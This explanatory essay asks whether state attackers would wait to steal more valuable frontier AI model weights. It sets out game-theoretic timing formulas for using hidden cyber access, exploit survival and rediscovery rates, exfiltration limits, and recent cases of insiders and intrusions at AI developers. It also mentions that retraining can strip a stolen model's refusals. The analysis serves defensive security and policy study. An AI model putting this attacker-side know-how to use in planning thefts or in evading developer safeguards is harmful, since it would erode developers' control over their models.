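# Patient state attackers and the timing of AI model weight theft

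## The argument that a state can wait

In the debate over AI security, a patient attacker is a state that could steal an advanced AI model now, or keeps the means to do so, but waits until a more valuable model exists. Many proposals for protecting such models are meant only to delay theft by a rival state, and a delay does little to hinder a state that already planned to wait.

Such a state would steal a file containing a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model puts out for a given input. For the most capable models, the weights fill terabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, concentrates on the weights because they are the product of the computing power, training data and improvements in method that make a frontier model (one that matches or beats the best of its time) expensive. It cites estimates of $78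 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, points out in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that these sums leave out talent and infrastructure.

A thief with a private copy of the weights also escapes the developer's control. The developer can't monitor how the thief uses the model or cut off access, as it can with customers. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but Nevo notes that further training can remove those refusals.

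To turn the file into a working service, a thief needs chips to run the model. RAND put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Tokens are the word fragments that language models process. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND thinks a thief might be able to infer it from the weights, but Nevo thinks this cannot always be done in full. The thief must also have engineers who understand machine learning and rebuild the software around the model. That software includes what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls scaffolding, which means added programs that help a model with particular tasks, for instance by giving it a calculator.

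Nevo considers all this minor compared with the cost of producing the weights. That is surely right for a single user. But a state that wanted a stolen model to do the work of thousands of analysts at once would need enough data centres to run it at that scale, and a price per token does not reflect that need. The state could, however, buy the chips and train the staff while it waited.

### Why so many proposals aim at delay

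RAND sorts potential thieves into five categories by operational capacity, a single scale that combines money, skill, staff and existing access, and matches a security level to each. Security level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professionals who make opportunistic attacks with moderate effort. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 the ordinary operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, and SL5 the top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They agreed much more about what the three weaker categories can do than about the two strongest, so the part of the scale that matters most for state theft is the least certain.

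AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes the most capable attackers as organisations of more than a thousand people that can run an operation for years and recruit people inside a company while their hackers work on its network. Some of the defences needed against them have not been invented yet. Nevo told the magazine that there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights. RAND lists well-defended organisations that have suffered severe breaches, including US intelligence agencies, the Iranian nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft.

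Short of SL5, then, a developer can lower the odds of a theft in any given year but not remove them. If a state tries steadily and has a 30 per cent chance of success each year, the probability that it has the weights within five years is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent, and its first success comes on average in a little over three years. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the five-year probability falls to about 41 per cent and the average rises to ten years. These yearly chances are invented, but they illustrate why people who think theft can't be prevented still want better security. They expect it to delay a theft, giving a country time to extend its lead, improve its defences or negotiate.

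The calculation assumes that the state takes the weights as soon as it can. A patient state does not.

### The four steps

The case against delay runs as follows.

1. A state can acquire the means to steal weights early and keep them in reserve.
2. Some model will be decisive, in the sense that possession of it would change the balance of power between states.
3. The state can recognise that model in time to steal it while the theft still matters.
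4. A defence that only postpones earlier thefts therefore gains the defender little, because the state did not need the earlier models.

The evidence differs greatly from claim to claim. On whether reserves stay usable, researchers have measured how long undisclosed software flaws stay secret, investigators have dated intrusions that went unnoticed for years, and political scientists have a formal rule for when a hidden capability is worth holding back. The claim that a single model could be decisive rests partly on strategic argument, though measurements of how far successive models have differed limit it somewhat. Evidence on whether a state could recognise such a model comes from the history of espionage, which records what spies noticed and missed about foreign weapons programmes, and from what AI developers now disclose about their models. The conclusion about delay is deduced from the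 other three claims, and scenario exercises in which participants play out the decision to steal provide a rough check on it.

The argument also depends on what the defender fears. In an interview, Luisa Rodriguez asked Nevo whether stolen weights lose their value once the next generation of models overtakes them. He answered that this matters for competition between countries, though even there a theft might give the thief years of advantage. His main worry was that somebody would use a model to do something terrible, and a better model released a few months later does not reduce that danger. The argument that delaying a theft does little for the defender therefore applies to competition between states. If the defender fears a terrorist with a dangerous model, each month of delay is valuable.

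A state that could copy one model after another without endangering its access would have no reason to wait. It would wait only if it expected a theft to expose the means it used and so reduce its chance of stealing a later model. The size of that risk depends on the means.

### Exploits, footholds and insiders

A state can keep an exploit, a working way to use a software flaw, without placing anything in the target's network for a defender to find. The most valuable exploits use zero-days, flaws unknown to those who could fix them. The main risk to the state is that somebody else discovers the flaw or that the target replaces the software. States can also replace exploits they lose. Nevo cites Chinese regulations that require researchers and organisations with any presence in China to report the flaws they find to the government, which, he says, passes them to its offensive cyber units.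 RAND notes that estimates of the cost of building an attack from scratch overstate the cost to a state that has already built its tools and can reuse them.

A foothold, covert access that an intruder maintains inside a network, is more exposed because it sits on the defender's own systems. Even so, according to RAND, most of the advanced groups that conduct such intrusions persist for years before anyone discovers them. Nevo's example is the SolarWinds operation that began in 2019, which investigators attribute to Russian foreign intelligence. The intruders planted hidden access in 18,000 organisations through a supplier's software updates and chose just over 200 of them for further intrusion. They copied large amounts of information and went undetected for about 14 months. The case is weaker evidence about access that lies idle until a crisis, since these intruders were spying throughout.

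A recruited insider can tell the state which model is worth stealing, which an exploit or a foothold cannot do unaided. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes states as already seeking access to American AI technology through recruitment and deceptive applications for remote jobs. RAND's experts disagreed about much else but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. However, insiders are hard to keep in reserve because they can change jobs, lose their permissions, have second thoughts or get caught.

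If the allegations are true, a criminal case at OpenAI shows that an insider can be discovered within days of acting. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, investigators believe he placed it around 28 September. Staff found it on 30 September, and a second device in his bag on 5 October. The charge was unproven at the time of that report, and the authorities had not publicly established that any foreign government took part. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reports that his lawyer denies foreign subterfuge and that OpenAI has "no indications" that he improperly accessed or removed model weights. Nobody outside the companies can say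 how many insiders have never acted.

### Two kinds of delay

"Delay" can mean two things, and they are not equally effective against a state that waits. A defender can push back the date when the state first has a working way to steal anything, or it can lengthen the time a theft takes, from the decision to take a particular model to possession of usable weights.

Write A for the date at which the state has working means, M for the date at which the decisive model comes into existence, R for the recognition lag (how long the state takes to learn that the model is decisive) and C for the time to complete the theft. If the means still work when the state wants them, it holds the decisive weights at

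max(A, M + R) + C.

If a state has the means to steal weights in 2027, the decisive model appears in January 2030, recognizing it takes three months and stealing it takes one, the state has the weights in May 2030. If better security moves A, the date the state has the means, from 2027 to 2029, the state still gets the weights in May 2030. The case against delay rests entirely on this. Security that moves A to January 2031 delays the theft by nine months, to February 2031. Raising C, the time the theft takes, from one month to seven delays it to November 2030, however early the state prepared.

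A state can plan its route and gather chips in advance, but it cannot copy the weights until training has produced them, so the full copying time still delays the theft. RAND considers the size of the file a help to the defender, since terabytes are easier to monitor and harder to duplicate unnoticed. According to AI Frontiers, copying the file would be trivial for someone with unthrottled access. If a developer limited all outgoing traffic from the machines storing a two-terabyte model to 20 gigabytes a day, the copy would take a hundred days, giving the developer time to notice it. The limit would not impose that delay if the intruder could get around it or carry the file out on a physical device.

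### The public record

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. However, RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing reports on a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Neither leak involved a known state operation.

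The nearest thing to weight theft in 2026 happened at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses and does not build frontier models. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes a notice in which Fireworks reported that its October breaches had affected "incomplete models" in a limited set of customer accounts. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, describes these as unfinished model weights. Investigators blamed a financially motivated criminal group, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. The case therefore has little bearing on whether states wait.

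Intruders have also gained some access to frontier developers' internal information. A Reuters investigation, carried by The Indian Express in November 2026 as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, recounts a 2023 hack in which an outsider took details about GPT-4. OpenAI says the hacker reached only company-wide message channels. In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several OpenAI employees' accounts and reached the company's main code repository, which OpenAI says does not contain its model weights. Another firm, Cathedral Systems, claimed in late October to have read internal Anthropic discussions of sensitive model details. Anthropic mentioned only business contacts and basic user records when it described the data. If outsiders with modest means got that far, a state could probably gain a foothold too, but none of these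 cases tested the harder task of getting from there to the weights.

Chinese companies have meanwhile obtained some of the value of American models without stealing weights, through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. Distillation yields an imitation, so it does not replace the theft of a decisive model, but it gives a state less reason to risk losing hidden access by stealing today's models.

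The lack of a confirmed theft is consistent with three possibilities: no state can reach the weights, a state can but is waiting, or a state has already taken them and nobody has found out or said so. There is some reason to take the last possibility seriously, because many national security experts interviewed by RAND said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

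In April 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). Their questions to Amazon, quoted in Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026), covered how it vets staff in privileged roles and how many Chinese nationals have access to weights.

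Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, went further in letters dated 30 September 2026 to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. According to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Khanna requested data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to the companies' model weights, along with an account of their defences. He warned that a single theft by China could wipe out the American lead, which is his version of the claim about a decisive model. The data on attempts could help show whether states are waiting. A series of failed attempts on current models would suggest that they are not, while an intruder who could have taken the weights but didn't would be hard to explain except by patience. The companies did not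 immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

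## Mathematical models of when to use a hidden capability

A state with hidden access to a developer's network must choose each year whether to use it. Using the access brings a gain now but may end it, while waiting could bring a larger gain later, unless somebody closes the access first. Axelrod and Iliev's *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014) models this choice for cyber attacks and espionage in general, using a formula adapted from one Axelrod published in 1979 on the timing of surprise.

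In the model, a "resource" is whatever lets the attacker exploit a weakness in a particular target's system. It can combine several zero-days, and it can include an insider or an employee whom the attacker has tricked.

### Stakes, Stealth and Persistence

Each year the attacker sees how much it could gain by using the resource at that moment. Axelrod and Iliev call this amount the stakes, s. The attacker does not know next year's stakes, but it knows how likely each size is. In their example, a die roll sets the stakes each year, so each value from 1 to 6 is equally likely.

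Stealth, S, is the probability that a resource will still work next year if the attacker uses it now. Persistence, P, is the same probability if the attacker does not use it now. P is normally higher than S, and P − S is the extra risk of losing the resource by using it. Both probabilities fall when the target is vigilant. A discount rate, w, expresses the attacker's preference for early gains. If w is 0.9, a gain next year counts for 90 per cent of the same gain today.

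The attacker can't control the stakes, so its best policy is to set a threshold, T, and use the resource whenever the stakes reach it. Raising the threshold increases the average gain per use but makes use less frequent. With a threshold of 5 on the die, the attacker acts on a 5 or a 6, and its average gain per use, G(T), is 5.5.

The value of the resource to its holder, V, is then

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV.

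The first half covers the years in which the stakes reach the threshold. The attacker collects G(T) and has a probability S of still holding a working resource next year. The second half covers the years of waiting, in which it collects nothing and keeps the resource with probability P. V stands on both sides because a resource that survives has the same prospects next year as it has today. Gathering the V terms gives

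V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)].

Suppose a resource has P of 0.8 and S of 0.4, with a discount rate of 0.9 and a threshold of 3. Four of the die's six faces are 3 or more, and they average 4.5, so the top of the fraction is 4/6 × 4.5 = 3. The bottom is (1 − 0.72) + 4/6 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52. Dividing 3 by 0.52 gives 5.77, which matches Axelrod and Iliev's table and is the highest value for any threshold at these settings. A threshold of 2 gives 5.75, so a small misjudgment makes almost no difference to the attacker. Waiting for a 6 gives only 2.94.

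The formula also yields a test for any single year. Acting brings s + wSV and holding back brings wPV, so the attacker should act when

s ≥ w(P − S)V.

The right-hand side is the expected loss from acting, which is the extra chance of losing the resource multiplied by what the resource would be worth next year. In the example, this is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.1, so the attacker acts on a 3 but not on a 2.

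### What makes patience pay

The attacker should set a higher threshold for using a more persistent resource. Axelrod and Iliev vary persistence (P) while keeping stealth (S) at half of P. When P is 0.1, the attacker should act every year whatever the stakes, because the resource will probably be gone by the next year. When P is 0.8, the best threshold is 3, and when P is 1.0, it is 4.

Stealth lowers the best threshold. With persistence (P) fixed at 0.8, the threshold is 3 when stealth (S) is 0.4, 2 when S is 0.5, and 1 when S is 0.7. An attacker that expects to get away with using the resource loses little by using it often. Persistence also makes a resource more valuable, but it raises the threshold.

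An attacker also gains by waiting when the stakes are occasionally very large. Axelrod and Iliev suggest a second die with faces worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, because the most important events in international affairs matter far more than typical ones. With the same P, S and w, the formula gives a best threshold of 8 for this die, so the attacker acts on half the rolls instead of two-thirds. If P is 0.9 and S is 0.1, the threshold rises to 16 and the attacker acts in one year out of three. If the stakes never vary, the attacker gains nothing by waiting. Axelrod and Iliev give the examples of criminals who sell stolen card details and terrorists bent on causing harm, who should use what they have as soon as they can and for as long as they can.

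Axelrod and Iliev warn that defenders who judge their exposure by the attacks that arrive when little is at stake will underestimate it, since attackers may be saving better tools.

### Stuxnet, rare earths and everyday espionage

Axelrod and Iliev applied their ideas to several cases, including Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. They reason that its Persistence was low, because it relied on four zero-days and the loss of any one could have weakened it. Its designers had worked hard on Stealth, and it went undetected for 17 months. The stakes were high, because delaying Iran's enrichment would be worth much less once the country could build a weapon. All of this favoured using the worm early, and the attackers apparently did.

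Their counterexample, which does not involve computers, is China's use of its control over rare earths, metals that electronics makers need. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler after a collision near disputed islands. China, which controlled 97 per cent of the world's rare earth exports, abruptly stopped exporting them, and Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China so that the same threat would not work again. Persistence was high, because China's hold on the market had lasted for years and would probably have lasted for many more. Stealth was very low, because everybody could see what had happened. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have saved this resource for a much bigger crisis. The case is awkward for anyone who expects states to be patient, because China had an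 ideal resource to hold back and used it in a dispute over a fishing captain.

Everyday Chinese cyber espionage does not fit a patient strategy either. Axelrod and Iliev wrote in 2014 that Chinese operators continually stole industrial and defence information when the stakes were moderate, and that targets often caught them. China denied the thefts. Axelrod and Iliev offer two explanations: the operators may have expected to lose access soon, or they may have expected many targets not to notice, since some took years. Either explanation could also apply when the targets are AI developers.

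A critic on a University of Kent blog rightly objected that these case studies never give the variables values or use the formula. In the espionage case, Axelrod and Iliev start from the behaviour and look for a value of P or S that would explain it. With three adjustable quantities, a reader could explain almost any attack this way. The same critic found the concepts very useful and thought it sensible to talk about them rising and falling. We can use them that way to work out what a patient state must believe about its access, but not to establish that any state believes it.

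### A rival formula with losses

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, objected to the model itself. They found the stakes too vague to use, because people in a polarised political setting treat every situation as high-stakes. They also objected that the model draws each year's stakes independently, when each situation depends on earlier ones. Finally, they thought the formula did not properly account for losses after discovery, such as the harm to US-German relations from the alleged American hacking of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone.

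Their alternative drops the stakes and the threshold. The attacker chooses a date, τ, and the value of using the weapon on that date is

V(τ) = (wP)^τ × G(τ) + the sum, over every later date t, of w^t × [expected G(t) × S^(t−τ) + expected L(t) × (1 − S^(t−τ))].

G(t) is the gain at date t, and L(t), a negative number, is the attacker's loss once the target has found the weapon. The weapon keeps producing gains for as long as it stays hidden. Compared with Axelrod and Iliev's separate yearly decisions, this better describes a foothold from which a state copies one AI model after another.

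Paulson and Griffin prove that when gains and losses stay constant or shrink over time, the attacker should use the weapon immediately if the gains outweigh the expected losses, and never use it otherwise. In the first case, waiting only gives the weapon time to expire.

Paulson and Griffin then let the gain move randomly up or down by a fixed step each period, and simulated this 10,000 times over ten periods. The best time to act was typically the last period with steps of 5, and around the first period with steps of 50. They conclude that a very uncertain future favours early use, whereas in Axelrod and Iliev's model a wider spread between ordinary and exceptional stakes favours waiting.

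The simulation only weakly supports that conclusion. In each run, Paulson and Griffin chose the best date after seeing the whole path, which no attacker can do. Their formula also applies Persistence only to the gain on the day of use and counts all later gains and losses in full, as if the weapon had certainly survived until then. This probably helps explain an odd result in their analysis of Chinese espionage, where cutting Persistence from 0.8 to 0.2 raised the share of runs in which the latest possible date was best from 24 to 35 per cent.

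The two papers mostly agree on the cases. Paulson and Griffin give Stuxnet a P of 0.2 and an S of 0.8, and they find that immediate use is always best when the gain varies only a little. For the rare-earth cutoff, they assume that in each period the gain rises with probability 0.8 and falls with probability 0.2. Waiting until the last date is then best in about half the runs, and they too think that China acted too early. This is their closest example to AI, because the gain is expected to grow.

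### Where model weights do not fit

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, the stakes are drawn each year from the same distribution, which the attacker knows, and this year's stakes do not affect next year's. They leave aside stakes that depend on their own past, which they consider relevant mainly over very short intervals. For AI models, that dependence is central even over years. Each generation builds on the one before and tends to be more valuable, and nobody knows how far or how fast that value will keep rising. A state deciding whether to wait must therefore guess the distribution of future stakes as well as which stakes will occur.

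*Games of Timing for Security in Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Laszka and Grossklags, 2015) also accounts for changes in security. It models an attacker who discovers a flaw and chooses when to use it. The flaw decays at a constant rate because others may find and repair it, and the damage from using it is inversely proportional to the defender's security spending at the time. The attacker gains by waiting only if that spending falls faster than the flaw decays. The paper's example is Windows XP. Microsoft announced in 2011 that it would stop supporting the system in 2014, and security professionals conjectured that attackers would save their exploits until then. A frontier AI developer that keeps improving its security is the opposite case. If the next model is worth twice as much to a thief but the chance of stealing it is half as high, the thief expects to gain nothing by waiting.

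A state can also make new tools. In *A Two-Period Game Theoretic Model of Zero-Day Attacks with Stockpiling* (Hausken and Welburn, 2020), the attacker divides a first-period budget between exploits for immediate use and exploits to store, and can build new ones in the second period. The attacker stores exploits only when making one now costs no more than the discounted cost of making one later, after adjusting for any change in the usefulness of stored exploits. Growth in the target's value does not affect this condition, so it leads the attacker to put more effort into attacking but not to store exploits. The result assumes that an attack in the first period does not spoil the attacker's access in the second, which fits poorly with the argument for patience. Even so, the model bears on a question that discussions of hoarding often skip, which is why a state would save an exploit it could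 replace.

### A rule for two generations

A simpler calculation, not taken from any of these papers, fits weights better because it replaces the die with a rising value. Suppose there are two generations of AI model. The current one is worth 1 to the thief, counting only gains made before the next generation arrives, and the next is worth g.

If the state steals now, it gets 1 and keeps its access with probability S, so its total is 1 + wSg. If it waits, it gets nothing now and keeps its access with probability P, so its total is wPg. Waiting is better when

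w(P − S)g > 1.

This is the yearly test from Axelrod and Iliev's formula, with the next model's value in place of V. The state should wait when the current model is worth less than the discounted value of the next one multiplied by how much stealing now raises the chance of losing access.

When w is 0.9, the answer depends heavily on P and S. The last column adds a third generation worth g times as much as the second.

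| Persistence, P | Stealth, S | Waiting pays, with two generations, if g exceeds | Waiting pays, with three generations, if g exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.39 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.78 | 2.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 11.1 | 3.3 |

In the first row, the access is durable and a theft will almost certainly end it, so the state should wait if the next model is worth at least 40 per cent more than the current one. In the second row, the access has an even chance of disappearing within a year, so the state should wait only if the next model is worth nearly three times as much as the current one. In the third row, the state expects to keep its access after a theft, and with two generations it should wait only if the next model is worth at least eleven times as much.

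Under the rule, waiting is rational only when the theft is likely to end the attacker's access. If P and S are equal, no value of g makes waiting worthwhile.

The third generation qualifies this for thieves who run a small but real risk. The bar in the bottom row falls from 11.1 to 3.3, because at 3.3 the third model is worth about eleven times the first, and an early theft puts that value at risk too. If value doubles with each generation, the thief in the bottom row should wait while it expects at least four more doublings, and steal every model once fewer remain. The thief in the middle row should never wait, because its chance of still having access halves with each generation, which exactly cancels the doubling in value, and later gains count for less than immediate ones.

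A state has less reason to wait if it can replace lost access. If a state that loses its way in has a 50 per cent chance of finding another before the next generation, the loss matters half as much, and the bar in the first row doubles to 2.78. The chance of finding another way in is probably lower after the developer notices a theft than after a routine software update, because the developer will be looking for intruders.

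Losses like those in Paulson and Griffin have the opposite effect. If each theft also brings an expected loss of 0.5 from sanctions or retaliation, the bar in the first row falls from 1.39 to about 1.19. The penalty takes a larger share of the gain from a modest theft now than from a large one later.

The analysis above assumes that the state has only one way in. A state with several independent ways in, such as an exploit in one product and an insider in another department, could use one to steal the current model and save the rest. The theft would still put the others at risk if it led the developer to search its whole network and vet its staff again. Such a state might steal some models and wait to steal others, so one discovered theft would not show that it had no ways in left.

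Defensive measures affect the two probabilities differently. Frequent patching and staff rotation lower Persistence, which pushes the state towards stealing early. Axelrod and Iliev expect a busy market in zero-days to lower Persistence too, because more people hunting for flaws makes it more likely that one of them finds the attacker's. Close monitoring of outgoing data lowers Stealth, which gives the state a reason to save its one good chance for a better model, unless the monitoring also stops the copy. A developer that improves its monitoring and sees fewer attempts cannot tell from that alone whether it has deterred thieves or led them to wait.

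### Waiting too long

A rising prize can lead a state to wait longer than it should. Suppose a state's way in will work for only one theft, P and w are both 0.9, and the prize doubles every year. Waiting another year multiplies the expected value of the theft by 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62. If the state believes the doubling will continue, it will make the same calculation every year and never steal anything.

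Meanwhile, the chance that the state's access still works falls to 35 per cent after ten years and 12 per cent after twenty. The expected value keeps rising because the prize grows faster than the chance of getting it shrinks, but the state will probably end up with nothing.

The state should stop waiting when the value of the model it could steal grows by less than about 23 per cent a year, the rate that just offsets decay and discounting. To do so, it has to notice that growth has slowed. Suppose the value doubles every year for three years and then stays flat. A state that steals when the growth stops has an expected gain, seen from the start, of 1.62³, or about 4.3 times the value of the original model. A state that takes another three years to accept that the growth has ended gets about 2.3 times, a little over half as much. The loss is larger if a rival country reaches the same level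 by its own work in the meantime.

In *A Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Conflict in Cyberspace* (2012), Schramm, Alderson and colleagues model two sides that may each discover the same flaw, and work out when an attacker should stop waiting and use its exploit. The longer the attacker waits, the more damage it can do, but the more likely the other side is to find the flaw too. They prove that under certain conditions the attacker need look only one step ahead. It should strike as soon as the expected growth in the damage it can do over the next step is no greater than the probability that its rival finds the flaw in that step, multiplied by the damage the rival would then do.

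In one example, the exploit's value climbs from 1 to 5 and then levels off, and the attacker's expected payoff peaks at five turns and declines after that. In another, the value goes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 3, 6. The attacker should strike at 5 rather than wait for the 6, because the rival has a 30 per cent chance of finding the flaw on each turn. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the last value were above 6.6.

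The one-step rule holds only if the value never falls and grows by equal or shrinking amounts. A prize that doubles in value each year grows by increasing amounts, so a state waiting for better AI models can't rely on the rule and has to compare stealing now with stealing at every later date. To do that, it needs to forecast how AI will progress over time, including when progress will slow down. If it underestimates progress, it will steal a model that soon loses its value and may have no access left to steal better ones. If it overestimates progress, it may still be waiting when its access fails.

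## How long stockpiled exploits stay usable

How soon a waiting state loses its access depends on the kind of access. Researchers have some measurements for exploits, but the two main studies date from 2017, when people and automated testing tools did nearly all the searching for software flaws. AI has since changed those conditions.

### A private stockpile, 2002 to 2016

States do not publish lists of their exploits. The closest substitute is a collection of more than 200 exploits belonging to a private research group that *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, calls BUSBY. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* describes the group's members as active in the grey market, where governments buy exploits, and the white market, where software makers pay for reports of flaws.

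Ablon and Bogart checked which of the flaws had become public by March 2016. More than half had not, so a simple average of the exploits' lifetimes would have been too low. They instead used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when many patients outlive a study. They estimated that exploits last an average of 6.9 years after discovery, with an uncertainty range of about 5.4 to 8.8 years. Individual lifetimes varied far more, with a quarter of exploits lasting less than about 18 months and a quarter lasting more than nine and a half years.

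These figures can be converted into the timing models' Persistence, the chance that an unused capability will still work a year later. Losing a quarter of the stock in 18 months means a Persistence of about 0.83. For the exploits that survived that long, it was about 0.87 afterwards. Exploits that BUSBY had bought lasted only 1.4 years on average, which gives a Persistence of about 0.5 if they failed at a steady rate. They may have failed sooner because sellers had sold the same flaws to others, though that is a guess.

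The rule for two generations of AI model covers two cases, one where access is durable and one where it is short-lived. Home-made exploits come close to the first case and bought exploits match the second, so a state that relies on bought exploits has much less reason to wait.

An attack may need more than one exploit, however, and Stuxnet relied on four. If a route into a network needs four exploits, each with a Persistence of 0.87 and each failing independently, the route stays usable for one year with a probability of 0.57 and for three years with a probability of 0.19. One spare for each exploit raises the three-year figure to 0.61. Ablon and Bogart thought a few backups might be sufficient, but they also advised planners to count on a specific zero-day mostly for near-term operations.

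A state can also build a new exploit when an old one fails. Half of BUSBY's exploits took 22 days or less to build, and almost a third took a week or less, not counting the time spent finding the flaw.

### Two rates of rediscovery

An unused exploit usually stops working because somebody else finds the flaw. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders found and disclosed a median of 5.76 per cent of the flaws in the stockpile each year. The share was under 1 per cent in a typical 90 days and 40 per cent over the whole 14 years. The yearly share had a standard deviation of 6.79 points, so it was much higher in some years. That may be why the median is lower than the yearly losses implied by the exploits' lifetimes.

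*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used a different method and found a higher rate of rediscovery. It examined more than 2,600 records of flaws, nearly all of them serious, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had independently reported it before it became public. Overall, 12.7 per cent of the flaws were rediscovered. The rate was 10.8 per cent for Chrome (195 of 1,798), 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android (77 of 352), but only 2 of the 57 OpenSSL flaws were rediscovered. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

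The first version of the paper had higher rediscovery rates for the two browsers. In *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), Herr and Schneier acknowledged two mistakes soon after publication. Some apparent rediscoveries in Chrome were flaws that Google's own testing system, or the same person, had reported twice. The team then checked the duplicates by hand.

Herr and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap with RAND to differences in data and method. People who report flaws to software makers tend to examine the same popular products, often with the same tools, so they frequently find the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart suspected that makers of private exploits look for different flaws and find them in different ways. Many publicly reported flaws are found by fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program junk data until it crashes, while careful reading of the code often turns up other flaws.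 A state's exploit makers probably resemble BUSBY more than people reporting bugs in Chrome, so RAND's lower rate is the better guide to how a state's stockpile fared in those years.

This evidence still comes from one group's stock, and it misses any discovery of a flaw that never became public. If a rival intelligence service found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet, the exploit still counted as alive. That is a serious gap for the question behind both studies, whether the American government should report the flaws it finds or keep them. It matters less for Persistence, because a rival's silent discovery does not stop an exploit from working, though the rival may expose the flaw by using it carelessly.

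Herr and colleagues provide one small piece of evidence from an actual state. They looked at five serious flaws exploited by US National Security Agency tools that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked. Someone had already caught one of the five in use, and the vendor had patched it. Herr and colleagues caution against reading much into this one-in-five rate because nobody outside the agency knows how large its full stock was.

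### Why some capabilities last longer

Ablon and Bogart found no statistically significant difference in how long exploits lasted by type of flaw, operating system, or whether the source code was open or closed. Their survival models included 127 exploits with few deaths among them, so they might have missed a real difference.

In the theoretical paper *A Matter of Time* (2018), the security scholar Max Smeets argued that cyber weapons are unusually short-lived, some more so than others. How long one lasts depends on the type of flaw, the access the attacker needs and the payload (the code that carries out the attack once the attacker is inside), as well as on the characteristics of the attacker and the defender.

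Some flaws are harder to remove than others. A coding mistake in a browser may disappear with the next update. Ablon and Bogart call flaws "immortal" if they are in products that nobody maintains any longer. They also found flaws that programmers had unknowingly removed while rewriting the surrounding code.

An attacker can lose access even when the flaw remains. An exploit that works only from inside a company's network is useless once the insider leaves or the company moves the relevant machines. A payload that destroys equipment prompts an investigation, while one that only copies data may not. Stealing model weights is also copying, but moving terabytes of data could draw attention.

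A skilled attacker can repair a tool when the target changes its software, but a strong security team makes such changes often. Exploits against an AI developer with such a team should therefore decay faster than BUSBY's average, which covers flaws in widely distributed products regardless of who ran them.

Smeets concluded that the decay of stockpiled exploits benefits great powers. This is probably because only a large, permanent staff can keep replacing exploits that stop working, so a weaker state's arsenal shrinks. The states most likely to want frontier weights are also the ones least affected by losing a particular exploit.

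### What AI has found since April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic held the model back from general release. It said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that one of them, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

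Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

Later totals are much larger but come from a survey. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic found 5,500 more in open-source software between April and October. Assessors had so far rated more than 33,000 as high or critical. Anthropic expects the true total to be at least five times higher, since only some partners took part in the survey. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande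 l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that 33 partners took part and that vendors had released just over 9,300 patches.

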